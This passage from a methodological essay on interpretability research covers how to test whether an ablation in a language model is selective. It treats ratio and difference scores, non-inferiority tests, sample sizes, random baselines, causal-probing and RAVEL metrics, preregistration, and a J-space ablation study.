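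The framework's page on pharmacology sets a much higher threshold. It borrows a scale from drug development on which a ratio below 10 means a drug is not selective, although Mechanistic Validity calls these thresholds "conventions, not laws". In its worked example, the intervention adds a direction to the residual stream. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rises from 62.1% to 69.2%, and perplexity on general text rises from 18.4 to 19.1. The page divides the first increase, 7.1, by the second, 0.7, and gets about 10. But accuracy is measured in percentage points and perplexity in its own units, so the ratio depends on the units chosen. In proportional terms, accuracy rose by 11.4% and perplexity by 3.8%, a ratio of 3.

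Other fields also use two-to-one rules. Lado (2025), for example, describes an index that counts a unit in an image-recognition network as face-selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other images. That convention is no basis for deciding how much more an ablation should harm one task than another.

In one situation, though, 2.0 can be justified. Suppose general damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from q₀ to q, and the steps fail independently. The ratio of the harm on a two-step task to the harm on a one-step task is then

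(q₀² − q²) / (q₀ − q) = q₀ + q

This is always less than 2, so compounding errors can't produce a ratio of 2.0. By the same reasoning, the ratio for a k-step task is always less than k, which suggests using the number of steps as the threshold. The earlier five-step example had a ratio of 4, which would pass with a threshold of 2.0 but fail with a threshold of 5.

Random guessing and ceiling effects weaken this protection. With a two-option control task, guessing hides half of the harm, so compounding can push the ratio for a two-step task close to 4. When a uniform drop of one logit lowered the score by 3.3 points on an easy task and 22.5 on a harder one, the ratio was nearly 7.

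### Dividing by almost nothing

The ratio is least reliable when the ablation has little effect on the coarse-ability task, which is the result we would expect if the ablation is selective. In the earlier example, a coarse-ability harm of 2 points gave a ratio of 22.5. If that harm has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 3 points, its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 8 points. The true ratio could then be anything above 5.6, or negative, or undefined if the harm is exactly zero.

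Rounding alone can make the ratio unreliable. In the pharmacology example, a weaker intervention raised accuracy by 3.3 points and perplexity by 0.3, a ratio of 11. Because the page rounds all its figures to one decimal place, the ratio before rounding could have been anywhere from 8 to 17.

Ratios can also vary between training runs. *Borrowed Geometry* compared the harm from ablating a chosen attention head with the harm from ablating one control head. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20. The chosen head did more harm in all five runs. But the run that the researchers examined first had the highest ratio, so it would have passed a threshold of 2.0 even though the average would have failed.

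Researchers who want a two-to-one rule can avoid the division by multiplying out:

multi-step harm − 2 × coarse-ability harm ≥ 0

This difference is 45 − 12 = 33 for ablation A, 50 − 60 = −10 for C, and 40 + 2 = 42 for E, so E now passes. The uncertainty also stays manageable, because a small coarse-ability harm no longer inflates the result.

### Why "no significant drop" isn't enough

Suppose a researcher tests the coarse-ability task with 50 questions, and the model gets 45 right before the ablation and 42 right after it. The drop from 90% to 84% isn't statistically significant. If the researcher treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, and the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is

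6 + 1.645 × 6.7 = 17

The data are therefore compatible with a loss of up to 17 points. The criterion "no significant drop" is also easiest to meet with a small test, so it rewards researchers for collecting less evidence.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the harm is small. The researcher chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable loss, and passes the ablation only if

estimated harm + 1.645 × standard error < m

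With a margin of 5 points, the example above fails. If the estimated harm were 2 points with a standard error of 1, the upper limit would be 3.6 and the ablation would pass, even though that drop would be statistically significant. An equivalence test applies the same requirement in both directions, so it also rules out a large improvement.

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, gives an example of a detectable but acceptable difference. Of the 12 models it tested for equivalence, four had statistically significant differences in score between the two languages. But the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

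Tests like this are rare in the related literature on compressed models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. None had a numerical margin set in advance.

Choosing the margin requires judgement. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 tasks. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, used 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion. Both papers acknowledge that the margin was chosen after the results were known, which weakens the test, because a researcher who has seen a harm of 4 points can choose a margin of 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this choice by reporting the smallest margin that its data would have passed. For a coarse-ability task, that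 number is the upper limit in the formula above, and readers can compare it with the loss they consider acceptable.

A margin in percentage points is too loose when scores are near 100%. If a coarse-ability score falls from 98% to 93%, the error rate rises from 2% to 7%, and the log odds fall by about 1.3. The same fall in log odds would lower a multi-step task score from 75% to about 45%. A 5-point margin on the easy task would therefore allow enough general damage to lower the harder task's score by 30 points. Researchers can use a tighter margin for easy tasks, or set the margin in log odds.

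Two models can have the same score and still give different answers. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found 145 in which accuracy was identical. In 128 of those, the two models got different questions right. An ablated model could likewise keep its coarse-ability score while many of its answers change, so the shares of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right are worth reporting.

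### How many items a verdict needs

If a model answers n independent questions with accuracy p, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a score is 7.1 points. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the squared standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their squared standard errors. The standard error of each harm is therefore 10 points, and that of S is about 14. A 95% interval extends about 28 points either way, so an S of 27 would not be distinguishable from zero.

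High accuracy reduces sampling noise, but an unpaired comparison still needs a lot of data. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n). Reducing it to one percentage point takes 1,800 questions per condition.

Pairing reduces that number. The researcher gives the model the same questions with and without the ablation and compares the answers one by one. Questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times add nothing to the difference. If a share d of the questions changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the harm is approximately

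SE = √(d / n)

This estimate is slightly too large when the changes don't cancel out. If the two runs were unrelated, 18% of the answers would change at 90% accuracy, so a standard error of one point would again require 1,800 questions. If only 5% change, 500 questions are enough.

Singh uses the same quantity to calculate how many questions an equivalence claim requires. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing when the true harm is zero, the formula is

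n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

In the median comparison that Singh collected, 12% of answers changed. At that rate, a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 questions, or 7,722 if the researcher ignores the pairing, and a margin of 5 points requires about 300. If the model has actually lost 2 points, the test with the 5-point margin has to distinguish a loss of 2 from a loss of 5. The m in the formula then becomes 3, and the test requires about 820 questions. Ablations may change more answers than compression does, so a pilot run is the best way to estimate d.

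Showing that a multi-step score fell by 45 points takes far fewer questions than showing that a coarse-ability score fell by less than 5. A researcher who can run only a limited number of questions should therefore use most of them for the control task.

These formulas assume independent questions. If a researcher writes five versions of each question about an animal's legs, a model that doesn't recognise the animal may get all five wrong. Miller recommends treating such a group as a cluster, and found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. Single-step questions built from the same numbers as a two-step question belong in its cluster too.

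The formulas are also unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions. A perfect score is the extreme case because its standard error is zero, even though a model that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of answering 50 questions in a row correctly. Even after 200 correct answers, which Sheng and Fu's sparse model often achieved on single rules, the failure rate could be 1.5%.

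For one-token answers, Miller suggests recording the probability of the correct answer instead of sampling an answer and marking it right or wrong. In an example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, this reduced the variance by two-thirds, so a third as many questions would give the same precision.

### Several coarse-ability tasks

Studies often test several control tasks and average the harms. Suppose an ablation lowers the score by one point on each of nine control tasks and by 50 points on the tenth. The average harm is 5.9 points, so if the multi-step harm is 45 points, S is 39 and the ratio is 7.6, almost the same as for ablation A. But this ablation harms the tenth control task more than the task in the claim.

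Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses the most harmed control instead of the average. The study ablated attention heads in three models and measured the effect on six families of questions, including arithmetic, dates, times and factual recall. Its selectivity score is

S_min = harm to the target family − largest harm to any other family

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the five heads selected for time arithmetic lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 on that family and by at most 0.486 on any other family, so S_min was 1.875 − 0.486 = 1.389. Quirke classed 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family as cleanly selective. In two others, the ablation harmed the target but also had wider effects, and the remaining three failed. For the invented ablation with one collapsed control, S_min would be 45 − 50 = −5.

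The largest observed harm is sensitive to noise and tends to grow as the researcher adds tasks. If an ablation harms none of ten control tasks but each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the largest estimate will average about 4.6 points, and there is nearly a 40% chance that at least one will exceed 5. A cap on the largest observed harm would therefore reject many selective ablations and penalise researchers for testing more tasks.

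Running a non-inferiority test on every task accounts for the noise more carefully. If any ability has fallen by more than the margin, the ablation has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, however many tasks there are. However, requiring every test to pass also makes the ablation more likely to fail by bad luck. If ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a little more than twice as many questions per task.

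An average is still useful for describing the results, as long as the study also reports each task separately. Readers can then see whether an average loss of 6 points comes from small losses on every task or a severe loss on one.

### Random interventions as a reference distribution

Researchers who ablate many random sets can see where the targeted ablation falls in the distribution. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this into a test. The researcher chooses how to draw random circuits and what share of them the proposed circuit must beat to pass, such as 95%. The paper's test of partial necessity checks whether removing the proposed circuit changes the model's behaviour more than removing a random one does. An easier version draws the random circuits only from parts outside the proposed circuit.

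A quantile of the control harms is a better threshold than the largest control harm, because the largest tends to rise with the number of random sets. A researcher who draws 1,000 sets would face a much harder test than one who draws 20. A single destructive draw, like the one in Xu's Pythia experiment, would also determine the threshold if the largest harm were used.

Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity* proposes a looser standard, in which the effect must be at least one standard deviation above the average for random ablations of the same size. If the harms from random ablations are normally distributed, about one random set in six would meet this standard. Xu's selected heads in OLMo also meet it, since ablating them caused 80.5 points of harm and the threshold was 75.6, even though ablating random heads from the same layer was destructive too.

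The comparison with random parts should use the quantity the claim is about. Comparing only the multi-step harms tests whether the selected part matters more than a random part. A claim of selectivity also needs the distribution across random parts of either S, which Huang used, or the coarse-ability harm. The framework's pharmacology page likewise recommends reporting the selectivity ratio for random components beside that of the target.

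### Scores from causal probing

Causal probing research has its own measures of selectivity. In causal probing, a researcher uses a probe to change or erase a property in a model's activations and observes how the model's predictions change. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score the intervention before looking at those predictions. They train separate validation probes on other data to test what the altered activations encode.

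Completeness measures how fully the intervention transformed the targeted property. Selectivity measures how little it altered the others. For each other property, it is

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's predicted probabilities) / (largest possible change)

When a study includes several other properties, Canby and colleagues average these scores. They then combine completeness C and selectivity in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

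reliability = 2 × C × selectivity / (C + selectivity)

They tested interventions on BERT using sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The targeted property was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). The table shows three methods in BERT's last layer, each at the strength that gave its highest reliability.

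| Method | What it does to the property | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | changes it | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes it | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erases it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

INLP, the repeated projection that Elazar and colleagues used, had the highest selectivity of the three, but its completeness was only 0.33. Likewise, an ablation can spare the coarse-ability task simply because it didn't remove much. S and R can't distinguish an ablation that failed to remove a property from one that removed a property the model doesn't use. Completeness can help, although Canby and colleagues suspect that erased activations get low scores partly because they correspond to no real sentence.

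Researchers still use these measures. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports all three for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The measures describe what probes can read from the activations, so researchers still need coarse-ability tasks to test what the model can do.

### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores interventions by the model's answers. It tests whether a method can find a part of the activations that encodes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, but not others, such as its language. The researcher gives the model a prompt about Paris and replaces that part of the activations with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. If the part encodes only the continent, the model should now say that Paris is in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

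The Cause score is the share of prompts about the targeted attribute on which the answer changes to the new entity's value. The Iso score (for isolation) is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their mean:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A simple mean of Cause and Iso is a poor pass criterion. If the model answers every prompt correctly beforehand, an intervention that does nothing will score 100% on Iso and about zero on Cause, for a mean of about 50%. Canby and colleagues' harmonic mean would be about zero. When RAVEL tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, four scored below 50% overall on entities that were not in their training data. The best method, which was trained on examples of both changed and preserved answers, scored 60.1%.

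Iso is an average, so it can also hide the complete loss of one attribute. Cities in RAVEL have six attributes, so an Iso of 80% could mean that each of the other five survives 80% of the time, or that four always survive and one never does. The benchmark's pairwise results are more informative because they show which attributes are hard to separate. Country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. With one method, changing a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time.

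Cause has an advantage over measuring harm to a multi-step task, because the intervention has to produce a particular new answer. General damage causes wrong answers, but it is unlikely to make the model say "Asia" whenever the replacement comes from Tokyo. A similar criterion could work for the earlier example of replacing "spider" with "bee" inside the model. If the replaced part carries the intermediate answer, the final answer should change from 8 to 6, and an answer of 5 or nonsense would fail.

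## Fixing the tasks and thresholds before the result

A pass criterion offers little protection if the researcher can adjust the test after seeing the scores. Suppose an ablation that should spare coarse abilities lowers a reading-comprehension score by 12 points. The researcher can decide that reading comprehension takes several steps after all and replace it with sentiment classification. They could just as easily report a different layer or ablation strength, switch to another control intervention or metric, or exclude questions that now seem ambiguous. Each change may be justifiable, but the researcher would probably not have looked for a justification if the ablation had passed.

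### What the freedom costs

Two possible coarse-ability tasks, five strengths and two metrics give 20 versions of the same test. Suppose the ablation is not selective, each version has a 5% chance of passing anyway, and the versions are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Real versions share a model, an ablation and many of the questions, so their results are correlated. If all 20 always agreed, the chance would be only 5%. The 64% figure is therefore an illustration, and the chance in a real study will usually be between 5% and 64%.

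Choosing the best version also exaggerates the effect. If the true S is zero and each of 20 independent estimates has a standard error of 5 points, the largest will be about 9 points on average.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of methods affects the conclusions of circuit discovery, the search for the components behind a behaviour. The study varied seven choices, including the search method, the ablation method and the metric, and took every option from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 combinations, all run on GPT-2 small for the indirect-object identification task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about its size and main layers. Two combinations drawn at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time.

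A researcher could have found support for almost any prior belief in these results. Early layers were most important in 3,620 combinations and late layers in 3,299. Agreeing on a metric in advance would have helped only a little, since the statements still differed 59.4% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but the main layers still differed 27% of the time among circuits of equal size. Mahale tested one model on one task, and selectivity tests may be more or less sensitive to such choices.

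### The order of work

The usual remedy is to divide the work into a pilot, a discovery stage, a written specification and a confirmation stage. In the pilot, the researcher runs the unablated model on every task and replaces any that are too hard or too easy. A pilot would have caught the problem with Huang's arithmetic control, on which GPT-2 scored 0%. Ablating a few random heads in the pilot also shows how many answers tend to change, which determines how many questions the study needs.

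In the discovery stage, the researcher uses one set of questions to choose which components to ablate and how strongly. The researcher then freezes the specification and runs the test on questions not used to make these choices.

Even when new questions guard against luck, a researcher can still bias the result through the choice of task. If a researcher tries ten coarse-ability tasks and settles on the one that the ablation doesn't harm, the ablation probably won't harm performance on new questions from that task either. The researcher should therefore choose these tasks during the pilot, before ablating any candidate components, and report every task tried.

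Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, separated discovery from confirmation in a study of sign errors, in which a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, in otherwise correct mathematics. They collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models, on matrix determinants and on integration by parts. They used 1,000 of these to choose the layers, a direction associated with the sign, and the pass thresholds. After recording these choices in git, a version-control system, they scored the other 2,253 solutions once. Twenty-three of the 29 checks passed, and they reported the six that didn't.

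The held-out solutions included correct answers, which allowed a test for wider damage. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs on the integration problems. It also spoiled correct minus signs but none of 72 correct plus signs, so it seems to have acted specifically on the minus sign. In Mistral-Small, it spoiled correct signs of both kinds. Qwen-2.5-72B never wrote a plus at the relevant point in its integrals, so this comparison was impossible. Researchers should specify in advance how to treat such a gap.

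The plan should also say when to stop collecting data. A researcher who tests after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes stricter rules. The researchers ran each condition once, never repeated a run that had given a valid result, and did not stop early for significance. One run kept failing to give a valid result, so before the fifth attempt they wrote down that another failure would count as missing data. It failed again, and they reported it as missing.

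### A causal test that stopped at the screening stage

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) describes how a model's poor performance ended one planned experiment and led to another. Shan asked whether a model can carry an operation, such as "next", from one set of symbols to another. The study used three sets of 16 symbols (the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings) and three operations (next, previous and mirror image).

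Taking one number at a time, Shan recorded the model's activations when it had to give the previous number and when it had to give the next. The difference between these activations should encode the change from "next" to "previous". Shan then added that difference to the activations when the model had to give the letter after "i". If the change carries over to letters, the model's output should shift from "j" towards "h". This intervention adds to the activations, whereas an ablation removes something from them, but the same planning would work equally well for an ablation.

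The first stage checked whether the tasks and measurements were workable. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave exactly the right answer 91.5% of the time and passed on nine of ten task families, so Shan continued. The second stage screened a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the three symbol sets and three operations. Only 60.6% of its 720 answers were exactly right, and only 11 of 36 combinations of conditions met the accuracy requirement. Shan had planned a blinded causal test next but did not run it. This was sensible, because an intervention can't reliably move a model from one correct answer to another if the model often gives neither.

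Shan then designed a new causal test with 36 candidates, one for each combination of two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six changes of operation. Shan used one dataset to choose the layers and find candidates that passed, and kept a second inaccessible until those choices were final. In each dataset, Shan measured a candidate only if the unaltered model gave at least 14 of 16 exact answers in every condition the candidate involved and some further checks were met. Candidates that didn't qualify still counted as tests with a p-value of 1, so leaving them unmeasured could not make the correction for multiple testing more lenient.

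Five candidates passed on the first dataset. On the second, two of them no longer qualified for measurement, two qualified but failed, and one passed again, with a corrected p-value of 0.007. The one that passed again changed "next" to "previous" between integers and letters. Two other candidates passed only on the second dataset. One of them had a slightly lower p-value than the confirmed candidate, but Shan did not count it because it had not passed on the first.

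The confirmed effect is only partly specific to the operation. The intervention moved the model 55% of the way towards the new answer, while a difference taken from the wrong pair of operations moved it 29%. Shan also repeated the test with different software and obtained the same 12 effect estimates, which is a good check on the code. However, the repeat used the same model and questions, so it doesn't test whether the result holds elsewhere.

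### Proving that the freeze came first

Shan kept the frozen choices in a private audit trail, so readers have to trust the dates. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness. It gives a hash of its plan, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Readers can use the hash to check whether a copy of the plan is unaltered, but not when the researchers wrote it. Mahale's plan is easier to check because it is in a public repository, with a tag marking the version from before the main experiment.

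*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stronger guarantee, committing to a test on a model that doesn't exist yet. The plan must define which future model will qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule, and may list tasks that the model must pass first. An ablation study could do this with open-weight models. Its plan would have to fix in advance the procedure for finding heads rather than name particular ones, since head 7 in the new model may have nothing in common with head 7 in the old one.

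### Predicting every cell

Researchers can also predict the whole pattern of harms an ablation will cause. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend stating what operation a component performs, then working out what an intervention should change and what it should leave mostly unaffected.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, made such predictions for a robot's memory system. They ran ten ablations on 16 tasks, marking in advance which tasks each ablation should harm and using the rest as controls. For example, they predicted that removing the memory of routes would harm only the two tasks in which the robot follows a route. Success fell by 90 and 46 points on those two tasks and by an average of 3.4 points on the other 14.

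One of the 14 fell by 16 points, although the system never stores a route during that task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to chance, because two equivalent versions of the full system gave different outcomes in 11.9% of episodes. Another control task, StopCube, was uninformative because the full system never succeeded at it. Requiring that the full system can do every task would have excluded StopCube.

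These ablations removed parts of a program built around trained models, not parts of a neural network. Zhang and colleagues could read the code to see which tasks used which memory. Researchers who ablate attention heads cannot do this, so their predictions are more likely to be wrong, and correct ones would be more impressive.

### A specimen specification

The hypothetical specification below uses the earlier problems about Maya's pencils. It tests whether a set of attention heads matters more for two-step arithmetic than for the separate steps. Each problem family contains one two-step problem and its two single-step versions, with the same numbers throughout.

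| Item | Frozen choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | In one named version of one model, ablating the selected heads harms two-step arithmetic selectively. |
| Tasks | Multi-step: the two-step problem. Coarse-ability: the first step alone and the second step alone. The model answers with a number only. |
| Pilot | Run the unablated model on 300 families. Adjust the size of the numbers until accuracy is 60–85% on two-step problems and 85–95% on each single step. If no size works, stop. |
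| Data | Generate 2,500 new families. Assign 500 at random to discovery and 2,000 to confirmation. |
| Exclusions | Remove duplicates before running the model, and nothing afterwards. Unreadable answers count as wrong. |
| Ablation | Replace each selected head's output with its mean over all discovery prompts. Use the same mean for every task. |
| Selection | Rank the heads by S on the discovery set. Ablate the top 1, 2, 5 and 10 together. Keep the smallest set that costs at least 20 points on two-step problems and at most 2 on each single step. If none qualifies, stop and report this. |
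| Control interventions | 200 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, drawn from the heads outside the selected set. |
| Measures | Harm in accuracy, with one-sided 95% limits. S is the two-step harm minus the average single-step harm. |
| Pass | The lower limit of the two-step harm is above 15 points. The upper limit of each single-step harm is below 3 points. At most 9 random sets equal or exceed the selected heads' two-step harm, and at most 9 equal or exceed their S. |
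| Fail | The upper limit of the two-step harm is below 15 points, or the lower limit of either single-step harm is above 3 points, or at least 10 random sets equal or exceed the selected heads on two-step harm or on S. |
| Inconclusive | Any other result. Also, whatever the harms, any run in which the unablated model's confirmation scores fall outside the pilot ranges or the ablation code fails its checks. |
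| Stopping | Run all 2,000 confirmation families once. Repeat the run only if it crashes before producing scores. |
| Reporting | Publish the pilot, the discovery results, every task tried and every departure from the plan. Label all further analyses exploratory. |

The 15-point minimum allows for general damage. In log odds, the largest 3-point loss possible on a single step is from 95% to 92%. The same drop in log odds would lower a two-step score by at most about 12 points, and compounding errors would lower it by about 6. A harm of more than 15 points therefore needs another explanation.

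The single-step tests determine the sample size. If the ablation changes 12% of the answers, 2,000 questions give a standard error of 0.8 points, and the upper confidence limit lies about 1.3 points above the estimate. An ablation that truly lowers single-step accuracy by 1 point would then meet the 3-point limit about 83% of the time.

Suppose that in the confirmation run, ablating the selected heads lowers accuracy from 74% to 46% on the two-step problems, from 91% to 90% on the first step, and from 90% to 88% on the second, and the selected heads beat all the random sets. The verdict is inconclusive despite an S of 26.5, because the upper limit for the second-step drop is 3.3 points, which exceeds the preset threshold. The researcher may not raise the threshold to 4 points or add questions until the result passes. The researcher may run a new test with a larger set of fresh questions if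 they freeze its design separately and report both results.

An inconclusive verdict is useful only if nobody later counts it as a pass or a failure. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) follows this rule by listing some of its predictions as unscoreable. *What Does a Harness Repair?* named "premise not met" as a possible result before the study began. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) set out the claim it would make for each possible outcome before data collection, which made it harder to soften a failure afterwards.

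Predictions are also more informative if researchers record how confident they are in each one. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists 14 frozen predictions with the probability given to each beforehand. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Readers can use the probabilities to tell which failures should have surprised the researchers.

### Does exploratory work need this?

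van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, proposed preregistration for research on language processing. A researcher who preregisters a study records the hypotheses and the planned analysis before starting it. They favour registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before anyone knows the results, so a negative finding has the same chance of publication as a positive one.

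Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One objects that many studies begin with curiosity about a model and no definite hypothesis. He cites a study which found that multilingual BERT transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structures, and doubts that the researchers could have known beforehand which differences between languages would matter. He adds that supervisors may steer students away from such work if preregistration becomes a mark of quality.

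In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn make a similar argument about interpretability. Researchers in a mature science can test one hypothesis against another, but interpretability researchers often don't know which hypotheses to consider. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would not have thought of nuclear physics. They also warn against rigorously measuring a quantity without knowing whether it tracks the property of interest. In one of their own projects, summary statistics looked promising until they inspected individual features and found that the statistics were misleading.

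If the chosen coarse-ability task depends on the ablated part, a risk that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged for the J-space, committing to that task in advance only commits the study to a bad control. Huang, for example, promised a larger rerun in advance, but it still used the unsuitable arithmetic control.

The reply in the dialogue is that researchers can label such work exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues agree that researchers should be able to relabel a preregistered study if the results are unexpected. Otherwise a researcher whose hypothesis fails may be tempted to search for datasets on which it holds. For example, a researcher who set out to show that certain heads do multi-step reasoning, but found that they do arithmetic in general, could publish that as an exploratory finding and test it on new problems.

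This answers most of the objection, because researchers can explore freely in the discovery stage and face restrictions only when they want to claim that an ablation passed a test. A striking exploratory result may still deserve attention, but its p-values don't have their usual meaning if the researcher chose the comparison after seeing the data.

Peeking is harder to prevent. A clinical trial clearly starts when the first patient receives a treatment, but anyone can ablate a public model before registering a plan. In the dialogue, one philosopher suggests registering before collecting any data. The other replies that this would allow only one preregistered study per dataset, and few papers introduce new datasets. This would seriously limit studies that rely on GSM8K or MMLU, but it matters much less for ablation studies that can generate thousands of new problems from a template.

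An analysis fixed in advance can also be the wrong one. Mahale's planned comparison made the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones, with different statements in 73% of pairs, compared with 68% for random circuits. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits looked more stable, at 27% compared with 42%. The paper reports both results and explains why the planned one is misleading.

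## The J-space ablation and the attempts to reproduce it

Most of the ablations described so far removed parts of open models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a selectivity claim about a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues report that with its J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many routine inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally.

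This prediction comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain broadcasts a small part of its information to many processes at once, making it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Routine processing does not depend on this broadcast. If the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, removing it should harm reports and flexible reasoning but spare routine tasks.

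### From the lens to the ablation

The method begins by finding directions that dispose the model to say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ would affect the stream at the end of the network. A Jacobian is a matrix of such effects. They averaged it over a thousand texts and over positions within each text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

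Here t is the token position where the change happens and t′ is the same or a later position. The model's output matrix, W_U, converts the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The product W_U J_ℓ has one row per token, and these rows are the J-lens vectors. The row for "spider" is a direction at layer ℓ that, on average, makes the model more likely to output "spider" at the same position or a later one.

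There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so together they can usually describe any activation. But the J-space contains only the activations that are weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, typically up to 25, with no negative weights. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors at each token position by projecting them out across a band of layers. They left a vector alone if its token was among the ten most likely next tokens in an unablated run. Without this exception, the ablation could have lowered scores simply by stopping the model from outputting the right answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

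The first test used two-hop questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The unablated model answered almost all of them correctly, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. The ablation impaired prediction of ordinary text much less. As a control, the researchers removed random directions over the medium range of layers and measured the effect on both tests.

The text test is lenient. It measures the share of positions where the most likely next token stays the same, but the exception keeps the ablation from directly removing the vectors for the ten most likely tokens. Predicting ordinary text also requires some inference. In one example, the unablated model's prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, the model's continuation was still plausible but more generic.

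### The same information in different tasks

Two other experiments avoid many of the problems of comparing unrelated tasks. Each involves several uses of the same piece of information, and swaps J-lens vectors instead of removing them. In the first, the model reads a passage whose language is obvious but never stated, and the researchers swap the vector for that language with one for another language. In the second, they change the vectors for line length, so that a count in the forties becomes one in the sixties.

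| Information | Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Language | Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Language | Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Language | Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |
| Line length | Give the number of characters | 46 | 65 |
| Line length | Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
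| Line length | Continue with matching line breaks | breaks near the right column | no change |

General damage would not change the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model also can't have lost the ability to recognise Spanish, since it still writes in Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages for language and eleven for line length, but these samples are small. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% for language and 24% for line length.

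The language experiment is better evidence than the one on line length. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four kinds of task, so the swap had something to change in each. During the line-break task, number tokens were essentially absent from the lens, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange and its lack of effect adds little to that observation. The numbers may have been missing because the model counts characters in a form that the lens can't read. In another experiment, swaps of small numbers at normal strength failed in all 48 trials, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a limitation of the lens.

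The language experiment also has a weakness. The researchers applied the swap only across the question, leaving the Spanish passage intact. A model continuing the passage can take its language from the nearest words, including those it has just written, but it doesn't have this cue when naming the language.

An appendix describes a third experiment, which comes closer to the two-by-two table of tasks and interventions. Each of its 63 items implies a concept without naming it. For example, one mentions croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. In the first task, the model names the country described, and in the second, it names a different country. Both tasks have the same answer format, but only the second requires an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, because the model must identify France to avoid naming it.

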